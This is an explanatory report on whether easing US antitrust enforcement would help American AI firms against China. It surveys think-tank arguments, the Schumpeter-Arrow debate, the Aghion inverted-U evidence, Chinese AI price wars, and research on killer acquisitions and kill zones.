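# What economic research on competition and innovation implies for AI and the race with China

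## The argument for easing antitrust and the economics behind it

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition policy, limits mergers, collusion and the abuse of dominance. The two federal agencies that enforce it in the United States, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), brought monopolisation suits against Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple between 2020 and 2024. Several of these companies now build, fund or supply computing power for the most capable American artificial intelligence (AI). Some policymakers and economists therefore want the agencies to hold back while the United States races China in AI. Others argue that rivalry at home keeps a country ahead. Economists have debated since the 1940s whether firms innovate more when rivals press them or when they are large and secure enough to afford the research.

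The appeal to China is older than the current AI boom. Sitaraman (2020), in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, noted that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent Alphabet, had answered calls for a break-up by pointing to Chinese competition, and that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg had warned of Chinese companies dominating the world market instead. Think tanks have since filled the argument out. It rests on four premises:

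1. Frontier research needs large firms with large profits.
2. Chinese rivals supply the competition that domestic rivals would otherwise supply.
3. Antitrust action weakens a country's technological leaders.
4. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, cost so much that only a few firms can survive anyway.

Few advocates hold all four premises in exactly this form, and someone could reject one and still favour restrained enforcement. The premises about profits and weakened leaders make enforcement look harmful. The premises about Chinese rivals and the expense of frontier AI make its benefits look small, because American firms would face Chinese competition anyway and few new American competitors could survive.

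### The case for restraint

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank led by Robert Atkinson, has argued hardest for easing antitrust. ITIF's *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* argues that the national debt is too high for Congress to match Chinese subsidies, so American companies will have to pay for the research themselves. Its main figure is that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple spent more on research and development in 2021 than the top 81 Chinese-owned firms combined. This figure doesn't show how much the country as a whole would spend if those five firms were smaller or had more rivals.

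ITIF cites past cases as evidence that antitrust does harm. The Justice Department made RCA, the largest consumer-electronics firm of the 1950s, give away its patents, and Japanese manufacturers benefited. A suit to split IBM made its managers timid, and ITIF says the actions against AT&T's Bell System helped foreign equipment makers. R Street, a free-market institute, repeats Atkinson's example of Xerox, which lost its market to Japanese companies after a long antitrust case, although American buyers got lower prices.

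ITIF's *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?* (2025) attributes Microsoft's and Google's large investments in AI to "fierce global competition". This assumes that competition makes firms innovate. ITIF and those who favour enforcement disagree about whether competition from China can substitute for competition between domestic firms.

R Street's argument is the closest to the premise about cost. R Street argues that AI development needs so much data, computing power and energy that the companies with the most capital are best placed to do it. The biggest companies had committed $320 billion for 2025 alone. R Street also expects them to buy startups, which gives venture investors a way to cash out, and to finance some of the newcomers that may later displace them.

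James Lewis makes a more careful argument, based on timing, in *Innovation and Antitrust in Competition with China*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a security think tank. Lewis accepts that good research links antitrust measures to more innovation, but he argues that the gains arrive late and that China might pull irreversibly ahead while the American system adjusts. He concludes that Washington should avoid harming its "de facto national champions". National champions are large domestic firms that a government shields or favours so that they can win abroad, and "de facto" means that nobody in Washington formally chose them. Unlike most of the others, Lewis's argument could hold even if competition turned out to be better for innovation in the long run.

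Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argues for easing antitrust without relying on a threat from China. He interprets studies of past mergers as showing no systematic loss of innovation, and often a gain in technology sectors (Jamison 2026, *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*). He concludes that whoever wants to block a deal should bear the burden of proof.

Some people also defend restraint because they think competition in AI is already strong. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" and said that they overtake one another on some benchmark every week. This argument differs from ITIF's, because if five American labs compete this hard, the pressure on each of them need not come from China.

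### Schumpeter and Arrow

The premise about profits comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that monopoly can encourage innovation. Under perfect competition, rivals copy a new product at once and drive its price down to what it costs to make. The innovator can't recover its research costs, and a firm that foresees this never starts the research. An invention is therefore profitable only if some period of monopoly follows it. Schumpeter expected later inventions to end such monopolies in a "gale of creative destruction", and he credited large firms with more of the progress of his time than small competitive ones.

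In this account, the *prospect* of profit is enough to attract funding for research, whereas ITIF's premise concerns profit that a firm already earns. A startup with no revenue can raise money based on what it may earn later. Existing profits become essential only where outside investors will not provide as much money as the research needs.

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compared a monopolist's gain from an invention with the gain to a firm in a competitive industry. Suppose a monopolist makes $60 million a year, and an invention would cut production costs so far that its owner could undersell everyone else and make $100 million a year. Developing it costs the equivalent of $50 million a year. An outsider with no profits to lose would gain $100 million a year, so it develops the invention. The monopolist would not, because $60 million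 of the new profit would replace money it already makes, leaving a gain of only $40 million.

Arrow conceded to Schumpeter that a monopolist may be able to keep more of what an invention earns than a competitive firm can. But in the passage that opens Shapiro's *Competition and Innovation* (2012), Arrow insisted on weighing that advantage against the monopolist's weaker incentive to innovate, since it already earns profits without the invention.

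The result also depends on the monopolist expecting no one else to develop the invention. If the firm in the example expects an outsider to develop it anyway, the firm will earn $100 million if it innovates and nothing if it doesn't, so its gain from innovating is the full $100 million. *Product Innovation Incentives*, a later theoretical paper, states this condition and describes a case in which a monopolist can have more reason to innovate than a newcomer. This can happen when the invention is a better product that sells alongside the old one, because the monopolist would own both products, while the newcomer would have to compete against the old one.

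Schumpeter and Arrow can therefore both be right. A firm has the strongest incentive to innovate when it would earn a lot if it succeeded and lose what it has if it did not try. How these two incentives balance as competition increases is an empirical question. The best-known answer is an inverted U, in which innovation first rises with competition and then falls.

### The case for domestic rivals

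Google may have had the weak incentive to innovate that Arrow attributed to monopolists. Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more powerful* (2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google engineers had built a chatbot more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but management held it back. One theory, according to the commentary, is that a machine that answers questions directly threatened Google's search business. Caution about releasing a chatbot that makes things up could also explain the decision. The commentary's larger point is that newcomers made the breakthroughs. OpenAI and Anthropic were startups, and DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap model shook stock markets in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund while Beijing was favouring Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba.

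Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, goes further and treats antitrust enforcement as a way to build national strength. His 2026 draft *Antitrust and Industrial Policy* describes subsidies and tariffs as aid to an industry and antitrust as discipline. Firms that can neither collude nor merge have to keep improving or lose customers. Antitrust also reduces the power of a dominant firm that controls a bottleneck to hold back the industries that depend on it.

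Wu argues that foreign rivals are not an adequate substitute for domestic ones. Japanese carmakers forced American carmakers to become more efficient and build smaller cars, but much of the profit went to Japan. A domestic rival applies the same pressure and keeps the profit in the country. Wu also suspects that weak competition among American carmakers in the 1960s was part of the reason they were so vulnerable to Japanese competition.

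For evidence, Wu compares four American industries. The government brought major lawsuits against the leading firms in computing and telecommunications. It was more lenient with cars and aircraft, where it prepared a case against General Motors but never filed it, and let Boeing buy its rival McDonnell Douglas. Computing and telecommunications grew faster and produced new leading firms and entire adjacent industries, while Boeing, General Motors and Ford continued to dominate the other two. A comparison of four industries cannot separate the effect of antitrust from the other differences between, for example, building aircraft and writing software, and Wu claims only that enforcement contributed.

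Two narrower objections concern the large firms. Asad Ramzanali and Joel Thayer, writing in ProMarket's *Big Tech Antitrust Trials*, agree that Google's profits paid for its position in AI, but object that much of the money came from an illegal monopoly in search. Sitaraman doubts that the largest firms are on America's side of the race at all. He argues that many operated in China or wanted to, and that a few big companies that depend on Chinese sales give Beijing more leverage than many small ones would. His examples date from before 2020, so each would need checking against what the companies do now.

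Support for choosing competition over national champions comes from both parties. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, urged the country to make that choice. Gail Slater, who ran the Antitrust Division in the first part of President Trump's second term, made much the same argument in a September 2025 speech that the law firm Mintz (2025) summarised.

The companies with the most at stake fund both camps, so knowing who received their money would not help a reader guess which side an author takes. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among those giving more than $10,000 in a year. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, which covers the groups that received the most money from its American policy team in 2025, includes ITIF, AEI, R Street and CSIS, but also Brookings and Wu's employer, Columbia. Brookings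 (2026) lists Amazon and Google.org as each giving between $500,000 and $999,999 in the second half of 2025.

### How to tell whether a market is competitive

Baasch sees healthy competition among five labs, while others see a handful of giants. They disagree partly because counting firms does not measure their market power. Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices above cost, or quality low, without losing its customers to rivals. The Lerner index measures the price side of market power as price minus marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), divided by price. A lower index means stronger competition.

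The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) instead measures concentration, by adding up the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. It ranges from near 0 to 10,000, the score for a market with a single seller. American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Five labs with equal shares would score 2,000, so even Baasch's market would count as highly concentrated.

A market with three equal firms has an HHI of about 3,333, but the firms can still compete hard on price. Suppose each charges $10 for a unit of some AI service that costs $4 to supply, which gives a Lerner index of 0.6. Customers buy 300 units a day in total, so each firm sells 100 and makes $600 a day over its running costs. If one firm cuts its price to $9 and all the customers switch to it, it sells 300 units and makes $1,500. The others then have to cut their prices too, and the price falls towards $4 and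 the Lerner index towards zero, while the HHI stays the same because the market still has three equal firms.

This happens only if the products are close substitutes, customers can switch, each firm has spare capacity and the firms don't collude. Jonathan Barnett, a law professor writing in ITIF's *Antitrust Undone*, sees something similar in cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle offer comparable services and customers can use several at once. In frontier AI, competition this fierce may not last, because a price near $4 covers the running costs but not the cost of developing the model.

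The remaining idea is contestability, which is how easily a newcomer can enter the market and displace the leader, however few firms there are today. In Arrow's example, the threat of entry raised the monopolist's gain from innovating from $40 million to $100 million before any rival had sold anything.

### What easing would mean in practice

The HHI has legal force in merger review. Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves a market's HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100, and the merging firms must rebut that presumption. Barnett reports that the current heads of both agencies have endorsed the guidelines. Easing antitrust could mean raising the thresholds, accepting cost savings as a defence more readily, or adopting Jamison's rule that the government must prove its case from the start.

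The agencies could bring fewer monopolisation suits or ask for less when they win. For example, they could seek a behavioural remedy, which regulates a company's conduct, such as by making it share data with rivals, instead of a structural remedy, which makes it sell part of its business.

Partnerships are the antitrust issue most specific to AI. A large technology company may invest in a developer and sell it computing power without buying it, and the agencies have to decide how closely to examine such deals. Lewis warns that blocking them would discourage innovation. According to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*, the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations.

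The courts have given the government less than it asked for. Two federal judges found that Google illegally maintained monopolies, one in search and the other in advertising technology, but both declined to break up the company. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, thinks the penalties are far too light. The advertising order makes Google connect its tools to rivals' and share data, which the Department of Justice (2026) calls substantial relief. The search ruling is under appeal, and MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC wants an appeals court to reinstate the suit that Meta defeated in November 2025. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that the agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company, with the trials of Amazon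 and Apple still to come.

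## How competition affects innovation: the inverted-U and its tests

Whether lawsuits like these speed up or slow innovation depends partly on how much competition an industry already has. The standard reference, *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues, 2005), combined Schumpeter's and Arrow's arguments in one model and tested it on British companies. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who co-wrote it, won a share of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics.

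### The model

Each industry in the model has two firms that make the same product, and their technology improves in steps. The firms are either level ("neck-and-neck") or one step apart. The gap can't grow, because whenever the leader moves forward, the laggard learns to copy its previous technology. The leader therefore gains nothing from further research and does none. All innovation comes from level firms trying to get ahead and laggards trying to catch up.

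The strength of competition depends on how far two equally advanced firms can collude. If they collude fully, each earns half of what a leader would earn. If they can't collude at all, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit. A leader's profit is the same in both cases, and a laggard earns nothing.

Suppose a leader earns 60 and a laggard earns nothing. Under weak competition, level firms earn 30 each, so a level firm gains 30 by getting ahead and a laggard gains 30 by catching up. Under fierce competition, level firms earn only 5 each, so a level firm gains 55 by getting ahead and a laggard gains only 5 by catching up. Fiercer competition thus gives level firms more reason to innovate, which the paper calls the escape-competition effect. It gives laggards less reason to innovate, because catching up only gets them into a price war, and the paper calls this the Schumpeterian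 effect.

Competition also changes how much time industries spend in each state. When competition is weak, laggards catch up fairly quickly and level firms have little incentive to break away, so many industries are level. More competition then mostly pushes level firms to innovate. When competition is fierce, level firms soon break away and laggards are slow to catch up. Most industries then have a leader that does no research and a discouraged laggard, so more competition slows innovation.

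The paper's formulas give rates of innovation for the example. The table assumes that the industry's sales are 100 a year and that, without doing any research, a laggard copies the leader 0.3 times a year on average. Every step forward by either firm counts as an innovation, including steps made by copying.

| Profit of each level firm | Gain from getting ahead | Gain from catching up | Share of industries that are level | Innovations per industry per year |
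|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 41% | 0.860 |
| 19 | 41 | 19 | 33% | 0.874 |
| 5 | 55 | 5 | 27% | 0.863 |

Innovation peaks when level firms earn about 19 each, but it is less than 2% higher there than in the other two rows. With these profits, the inverted U disappears if the copying rate is below about 0.15, where innovation always falls as competition grows, or above about 0.51, where it always rises.

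In general, the easier copying is, the more neck-and-neck industries there are and the more competition it takes to reach the peak. In AI, fast followers match the frontier some months later at a much lower cost, so on this point the model favours more competition among labs. But its assumption that leaders stop doing research fits AI labs badly, since a leading lab starts on its next system without waiting for others to catch up.

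### The British evidence

Aghion and colleagues studied 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the companies' US patents, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. They measured competition as one minus the industry's average Lerner index, so 1 means perfect competition. Company accounts don't show marginal cost, so the researchers approximated the index by subtracting the cost of capital from operating profit and dividing the result by sales.

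A correlation between competition and innovation would not show which caused which, because a successful inventor may drive out its rivals and so reduce competition. The researchers therefore looked at changes in competition that came from government policy: the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European Single Market, and remedies that followed investigations by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, then Britain's competition authority. They still found the inverted U, so some of the evidence for it comes from antitrust action, in industries such as brewing, car parts and razor blades.

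Patenting peaked at a competition score of about 0.95, or a profit margin of about 5% of sales. The median score was close to this, so many industries fell on each side of the peak. The British curve was much steeper than the one in the worked example. According to the paper's estimates, an industry with a 13% margin would produce about 30% as many weighted patents as at the peak, and one with no margin would produce about 56% as many.

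A lab's profit margin can't show where AI falls on this curve. A lab that spends more on research than it earns has a negative margin, so its competition score would be above 1, the value for perfect competition. Yet the same lab might charge customers several times what it costs to serve them.

The original paper used a quadratic curve, which has to turn down somewhere if it bends at all. To test how much the result depended on that choice, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, fitted a more flexible curve to the same data and put the probability of a rise followed by a fall at over 99%. But this held only because the analysis forced every industry's curve to have the same shape. Gelman also questioned whether patents and profit margins are good measures of innovation and competition, and noted that the original paper related patents to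 margins in the same year, although research takes time.

### Later tests

Studies of American manufacturing disagree with the British study and with one another. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, used exchange-rate movements to isolate changes in competition and found that more competition went with slightly fewer weighted patents. Hashmi attributes this to American industries being less neck-and-neck than British ones, which made competition's discouraging effect on laggards more important. The data supported this explanation, although differences between the two samples could also explain the gap. Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, used more than two decades of data and found faster progress in more competitive industries, measured by either patents or productivity growth.

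*Competition and Innovation Revisited* (Garfinkel and Hammoudeh, 2025) avoids averaging over whole industries. It studies how rivals responded when the US Food and Drug Administration gave one company's drug "breakthrough" status, which suddenly put that company ahead. The rivals' responses generally followed an inverted U, depending on how competitive the market for that kind of treatment had been beforehand.

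In their review of this literature, *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) list studies from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France that support the inverted U, and studies from Sweden and Japan that contradict it. In Spain, researchers found that competition increased innovation, possibly because weak firms innovate to avoid bankruptcy. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well", but that the relationship is positive more often than negative. Their assessment is not fully independent, because Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper.

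Their review also covers studies that model one industry in detail, which provide more evidence on how many firms are enough. In hard-disk drives, Igami and Uetake estimated that innovation increased when a market went from one firm to two and from two to three, with no clear pattern after that, so their curve rises to a plateau instead of falling. For computer processors, Goettler and Gordon estimated that Intel would have innovated about 4% more without its rival AMD, because a monopolist selling a durable product has to improve it to persuade existing owners to buy again. Customers were still better off with AMD in the market because prices were lower.

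Griffith and Van Reenen argue that the inverted U "clearly" does not justify leniency towards firms with market power. It gives authorities a reason to weigh possible losses of innovation only where competition is already intense. They cite a former chief economist of the European Commission's competition department, who argued that the most disputed mergers tend to occur in markets with little competition, where losing a competitor would reduce innovation. The same reasoning supports advocates of restraint if they can show that competition in AI is already intense, as Baasch believes.

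### Can Chinese rivals replace American ones?

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research group sceptical of broad antitrust enforcement, argues in *The Missing Rival*, a post on its blog Truth on the Market, that regulators have left China out of their analysis of AI. ICLE says they worry about Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic but hardly consider Chinese developers when they define markets or predict harm. The objection is fair where customers would switch to a Chinese model if an American lab raised its prices, because leaving out the Chinese lab would then overstate the American lab's market power.

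In the 2005 model, two firms sell to the same customers, and each decides how much to spend on research based on the profit it expects. One of those firms could be foreign, but the model applies only by analogy to the claim that the United States and China will innovate faster because they are "neck and neck". A country's lead depends on the combined achievements of all its firms, and its government may value that lead for military reasons that aren't reflected in any firm's profits.

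The closest evidence on Chinese competition comes from manufacturing. In *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) matched three decades of US patents to the companies that owned them. In industries where import competition increased more, American firms' sales, profits, research spending and patenting fell. The declines were largest among firms that were initially less profitable, as one would expect if competition discourages laggards.

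Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, found the opposite in twelve European countries between 1996 and 2007. The firms most exposed to Chinese imports innovated more. To test whether imports were the cause, they used the removal of import quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. However, Campbell and Mau (2021), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, found coding errors in one of the paper's important checks. After correcting the errors, they found no statistically significant link between Chinese competition and patents. Bloom and colleagues published a reply in the same journal.

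Griffith and Van Reenen report that Bloom and other co-authors later applied Autor's method to the European data and still found a positive effect. They suggest that the inverted U explains why the European and American results differ. In their account, European markets were more regulated and fragmented in the 1990s, so Chinese imports moved them towards the peak, while American markets were already competitive enough for imports to push them past it. This explanation is plausible, but economists proposed it after seeing both results.

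If the inverted-U is right, it weakens the case for relying on Chinese competition to keep American AI firms innovative. Chinese competition increases innovation where firms face too little competition, but additional American rivals would too, and it reduces innovation where firms already face too much. Relying on China alone makes sense only if Chinese labs have by themselves brought competition close to the level at which innovation peaks, and none of these studies can show that.

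The kind of foreign rival may also matter. Yue Maggie Zhou and Xiaoyang Li found that American manufacturers spent more on research and produced more valuable patents when imports from high-wage countries increased, according to the University of Michigan's *Innovation gets a boost with the right competition*. However, an earlier version of the European study by Bloom and colleagues found that imports from developed countries had no effect on innovation.

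Sakakibara and Porter (2001), in *Competing At Home To Win Abroad*, found that Japanese industries with more domestic rivalry had larger shares of world exports, especially where research spending was high. They measured rivalry by how much firms' market shares shifted, so even an industry with few firms counts as competitive if they keep taking customers from one another. Industries that the government protected from imports exported less, so foreign competition seems to have helped Japanese firms too. But export share doesn't measure innovation, and new products could have caused the shifts in market share.

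None of these studies covers AI developers, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. Much of China's early advantage in manufacturing came from low wages, which American firms could rarely offset by inventing something. Chinese AI labs compete with technology close to the frontier, so American labs may be able to pull ahead by improving their own models, as firms with similar technology do in the 2005 economic model. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so American startups can build on them even as those models take customers from American labs. A lab with generous investors can also keep up its research when profits fall, which many of the manufacturers in Autor's study evidently could not do.

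### Rivalry inside China

China's example doesn't clearly support national champions either. *Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion et al., 2015) used data on medium and large Chinese companies from 1998 to 2007. It found that subsidies and tax breaks were associated with faster productivity growth when the government gave them to competitive industries, or distributed them in ways that encouraged competition within an industry. Productivity growth among manufacturers is not the same as advancing the technological frontier, but the result is evidence against supporting a single firm.

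China's AI industry has both government funding and fierce competition. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin 2026) reports that more than thirty provincial governments fund AI companies in competition with one another, sometimes against the central government's priorities. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. In May 2026 DeepSeek announced a permanent 75% price cut for its V4-Pro model. Chinese commentators call this *neijuan*, or involution, meaning competition so intense that it destroys profits across the industry.

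China also has more capable developers than the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. Some of the developers are unexpected, such as Meituan, a food-delivery company. It trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips and released it in June 2026. By the end of that month, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul argues that this variety protects China if one or two companies fail.

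The price war might mean that Chinese AI is past the peak of the inverted U. Lin reports that it has badly hurt mid-sized developers, and that firms poach one another's researchers instead of training new ones. Guo and Xu (2026) argue in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* that weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices will prevent China from leading in AI. But new competitors were still arriving two years after the first price cuts. Many have a parent company or a provincial government that pays for their research, so low profits from selling AI discourage them less than they would the firms in the 2005 model.

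Comparing China with the United States also doesn't settle whether more rivals help innovation. China has more developers, but its best models are still some months behind the best American ones. However, American export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy, and American labs have more money, so we can't infer the effect of competition from the gap.

### Why both sides cite Aghion

Aghion's early work supports the case for large profits. In the growth model that he and Howitt published in 1992, which follows Schumpeter, outsiders make all the innovations in the hope of monopoly profit, so competition always slows growth. As the 2005 paper points out, competition policy is harmful in such models for the same reason that patent protection is helpful. Goldstein and Salib (2026) cite this side of Aghion and Howitt's work when they suggest that some market power in AI might be good.

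In the 2005 model, established firms can innovate too, and competition can give them more reason to do so by cutting their existing profits. Citing only the 1992 model therefore leaves out a correction that Aghion and Howitt made themselves.

In his recent statements about AI, Aghion mostly warns that successful firms may shut out new ones. In a video speech to a Shanghai conference in September 2026, he estimated that AI could add more than one percentage point a year to productivity growth over the next decade, but said the gains could be smaller if governments fail to limit market concentration (Caixin, *Tech Monopolies Could Blunt AI's Economic Gains, Warns Nobel Laureate Aghion*, 2026). He compared AI with the American information-technology boom of 1996 to 2005. He said that a few "superstar" firms grew quickly in that boom, that fewer new firms entered from about 2000, and that productivity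 growth later fell (Chen Yangyuan, Yicai, 2026). He is most concerned about the suppliers AI developers depend on, and Sina Finance (2026) reports that he named cloud computing and graphics processors as concentrated markets.

The order of events in the boom doesn't prove that concentration caused the slowdown, and Aghion's warning about AI is a forecast. He is open to government support for the industry. In November he urged the European Union to encourage new AI companies and relax its limits on state aid, according to Euronews' *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says* (2026).

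## What startup takeovers and antitrust remedies have done to innovation

Aghion's worry that successful firms shut out new ones applies most directly to takeovers, because a dominant firm can buy a startup before it becomes a rival. But takeovers are also how most founders and investors get paid. Barnett (2023) reports in *"Killer Acquisitions" Reexamined* that takeovers made up 92% of successful exits by American venture-backed startups between 2004 and 2019.

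In a killer acquisition, a firm takes over a rival's project to shut it down, and customers lose a product they might have had. A kill zone is a line of business that investors avoid because a dominant firm is likely to buy, copy or drive out any entrant. The harm is that some startups never get funding, even if the dominant firm keeps developing everything it buys. An ordinary takeover can instead encourage entry, because a good price leads other people to found startups in the hope of selling them. Economists call this entry for buyout.

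### Killer acquisitions in the drug industry

The American company Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug that treats infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor and never developed it. To measure how common such cases are, *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects before and after any change of owner. It counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's business if one of the buyer's own drugs or projects treated the same kind of disease by the same biological mechanism.

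In an average year, 17.5% of the acquired projects without an overlap showed development activity, against 13.4% of those with one. The researchers assumed that some overlapping deals were killer acquisitions, with no chance of development, and that projects in the rest were developed at the normal rate of 17.5%. Killer acquisitions would have to make up 23.4% of overlapping deals to bring the average down to 13.4%. Since overlapping deals were 22.7% of the total, killer acquisitions come to 5.3% of all deals. The estimate rises to 7.4% if the normal rate is instead taken from projects that nobody bought, which were developed more often. The two estimates amount to 46 and 63 deals a year, though the method doesn't identify which ones.

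The pattern fits Arrow's argument about monopolists. Development fell mainly where the buyer had more profit to protect, because it faced few competing drugs or its own patent had years left to run. The decline also held for startups with a single drug, which rules out the explanation that buyers kept a startup's best project and dropped the others. Overlapping deals clustered just below the value at which companies had to notify the FTC. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that about 13 more projects a year would have continued if overlapping projects had developed at the same rate as projects nobody bought. They leave open whether society loses overall, because the prospect of a sale may also lead people to start more projects.

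The drug study's result may not carry over to software. A patent stops others from rebuilding an abandoned drug, but competitors can often write a program similar to one a buyer has shut down. Software companies also often buy startups for their staff, so closing the product doesn't prove that the buyer wanted to suppress it. In the drug study, by contrast, only 22% of the startups' inventors moved to the buyer. There is also no public register that tracks software projects the way drug databases track clinical trials.

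### How a kill zone could form

*Kill Zone* (Zingales, Kamepalli and Rajan, 2020) explains how takeovers by large platforms could lead to fewer startups, even when the platforms pay well for them. A new platform needs apps before ordinary users will join, and app designers have to spend money adapting their products to it. Designers who expect the dominant platform to buy the newcomer soon have a reason to wait, because the buyer will then add the better technology to the platform they already use, and they will get it for free.

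Suppose each designer would gain 2 a year from working with the better platform until the takeover, and the one-off cost of adapting to it is spread evenly among designers from 0 to 10. If the takeover comes after one year, adapting is worthwhile only for the 20% of designers whose cost is below 2. If regulators delay the takeover by two more years, the total gain rises to 6, and 60% of designers adapt.

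With fewer apps, the newcomer attracts fewer users and so earns less from advertisers. This lowers its value as an independent company, so the dominant platform can buy it for less. Investors foresee the low price and fund fewer startups. Lenient merger policy makes a sale more likely, but it can still discourage entry, even if the dominant firm threatens no one. The mechanism depends on switching costs and on network effects, which make a platform more useful as more people join. Zingales and colleagues suggest that requiring platforms to work with one another would weaken the mechanism without a ban on mergers.

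To test this, they took every software company that Google or Facebook bought for more than $500 million between 2006 and 2018. They then measured early-stage venture investment in startups with similar business descriptions as a share of all venture investment in software. Over the three years after a purchase, this share fell by more than 40% and the number of funding deals by more than 20%. Large purchases by other software companies also preceded a decline, but only about a third as big.

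There were only nine such takeovers, seven by Google and two by Facebook, so one or two unusual markets could change the average. Investment in these markets had also begun to fall before the purchases. Zingales and colleagues call it premature to base antitrust policy on their model and "limited evidence".

Two larger studies reached similar conclusions. Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, in *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, examined purchases by six American technology giants between 2003 and 2021. After one of them first bought a company in a product market, fewer companies entered that market and venture funding fell, in both the United States and Europe. Affeldt and Kesler (2021), in *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions*, found that when one of the five largest technology companies bought an app in Google's Android store, the developers of competing apps updated them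 less and moved their effort to other products, and fewer new apps entered. Prices didn't change.

Fewer startups may enter a market after a takeover for reasons other than investors' fear of the buyer. Koski and colleagues note that startups may have entered hoping a giant would buy them, and lost interest once it bought another company. Zingales and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking only at startups that were similar to the target but not close substitutes, and still found a decline.

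### Evidence that takeovers attract investment

*Kill Zones?* (Prado, 2021) found instead that venture funding for American startups rose by an average of 30.7% over the four quarters after one of the five giants bought a startup in the same segment. In Europe, it rose by 32.1% in the first quarter. Both effects faded within months. Prado later published a version of the study with Johannes Bauer.

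Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025), in *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*, found a much larger rise. They compared the markets around 2,023 American startups that any company bought between 2014 and 2016 with the markets around similar startups that stayed independent. Venture investment near the acquired startups tripled, which Jin and colleagues attribute to investors treating a purchase as a sign that a market is promising. The effect of purchases by the five giants did not differ significantly from that of others. (Jin has worked full-time at Amazon, and both Jin and Wagman at the FTC.)

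*Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025), the newest study of purchases by large digital firms, uses patent data instead. It covers more than 1,000 takeovers by the five giants, Cisco, Intel and Qualcomm. Patenting in the startup's field usually rose before the purchase and generally kept rising afterwards, mainly where further purchases followed. Other companies also cited the acquired patents more often. These results are evidence against the claim that buyers routinely bury technology, and they are somewhat more credible because Ederer also co-wrote the drug study. But most of the startups held no patents, so the study provides little evidence about what happened to their products. Most of the startups' employees had left the buyer within three years, and citations rose more where fewer stayed, possibly because those who left took their knowledge elsewhere.

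The studies differ in which takeovers they include, how they draw the boundaries of a market, and what they measure.

| Study | Takeovers | Boundaries of the market | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zingales and colleagues | 9 purchases above $500 million by Google and Facebook | Startups with similar descriptions | Early-stage funding over three years |
| Koski and colleagues | Purchases by six giants | More than 740 product categories | Entry and funding over up to ten years |
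| Prado | Almost 400 purchases by five giants | More than 170 industry segments | Funding over the next few quarters |
| Jin and colleagues | 2,023 startups, any buyer | Startups with similar descriptions | Venture funding |
| Ederer and colleagues | More than 1,000 purchases by eight firms | Patent classes | Patents and citations |

The findings may conflict partly because of timing. A purchase could attract investment for a few quarters, as Prado found, and still discourage founders over several years, as Koski and colleagues found. Deal size may also matter, because investors learn little about regulators from a small purchase, but when regulators allow one above $500 million, investors learn that similar deals will probably pass.

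Neither point explains why Jin and colleagues found no difference between the giants and other buyers. Their sample may contain too few purchases by giants to detect a difference. In earlier work, they found that the five giants made only 1.42% of all takeovers of technology firms in the 2010s. At that rate, the giants would have bought about 29 of the 2,023 startups.

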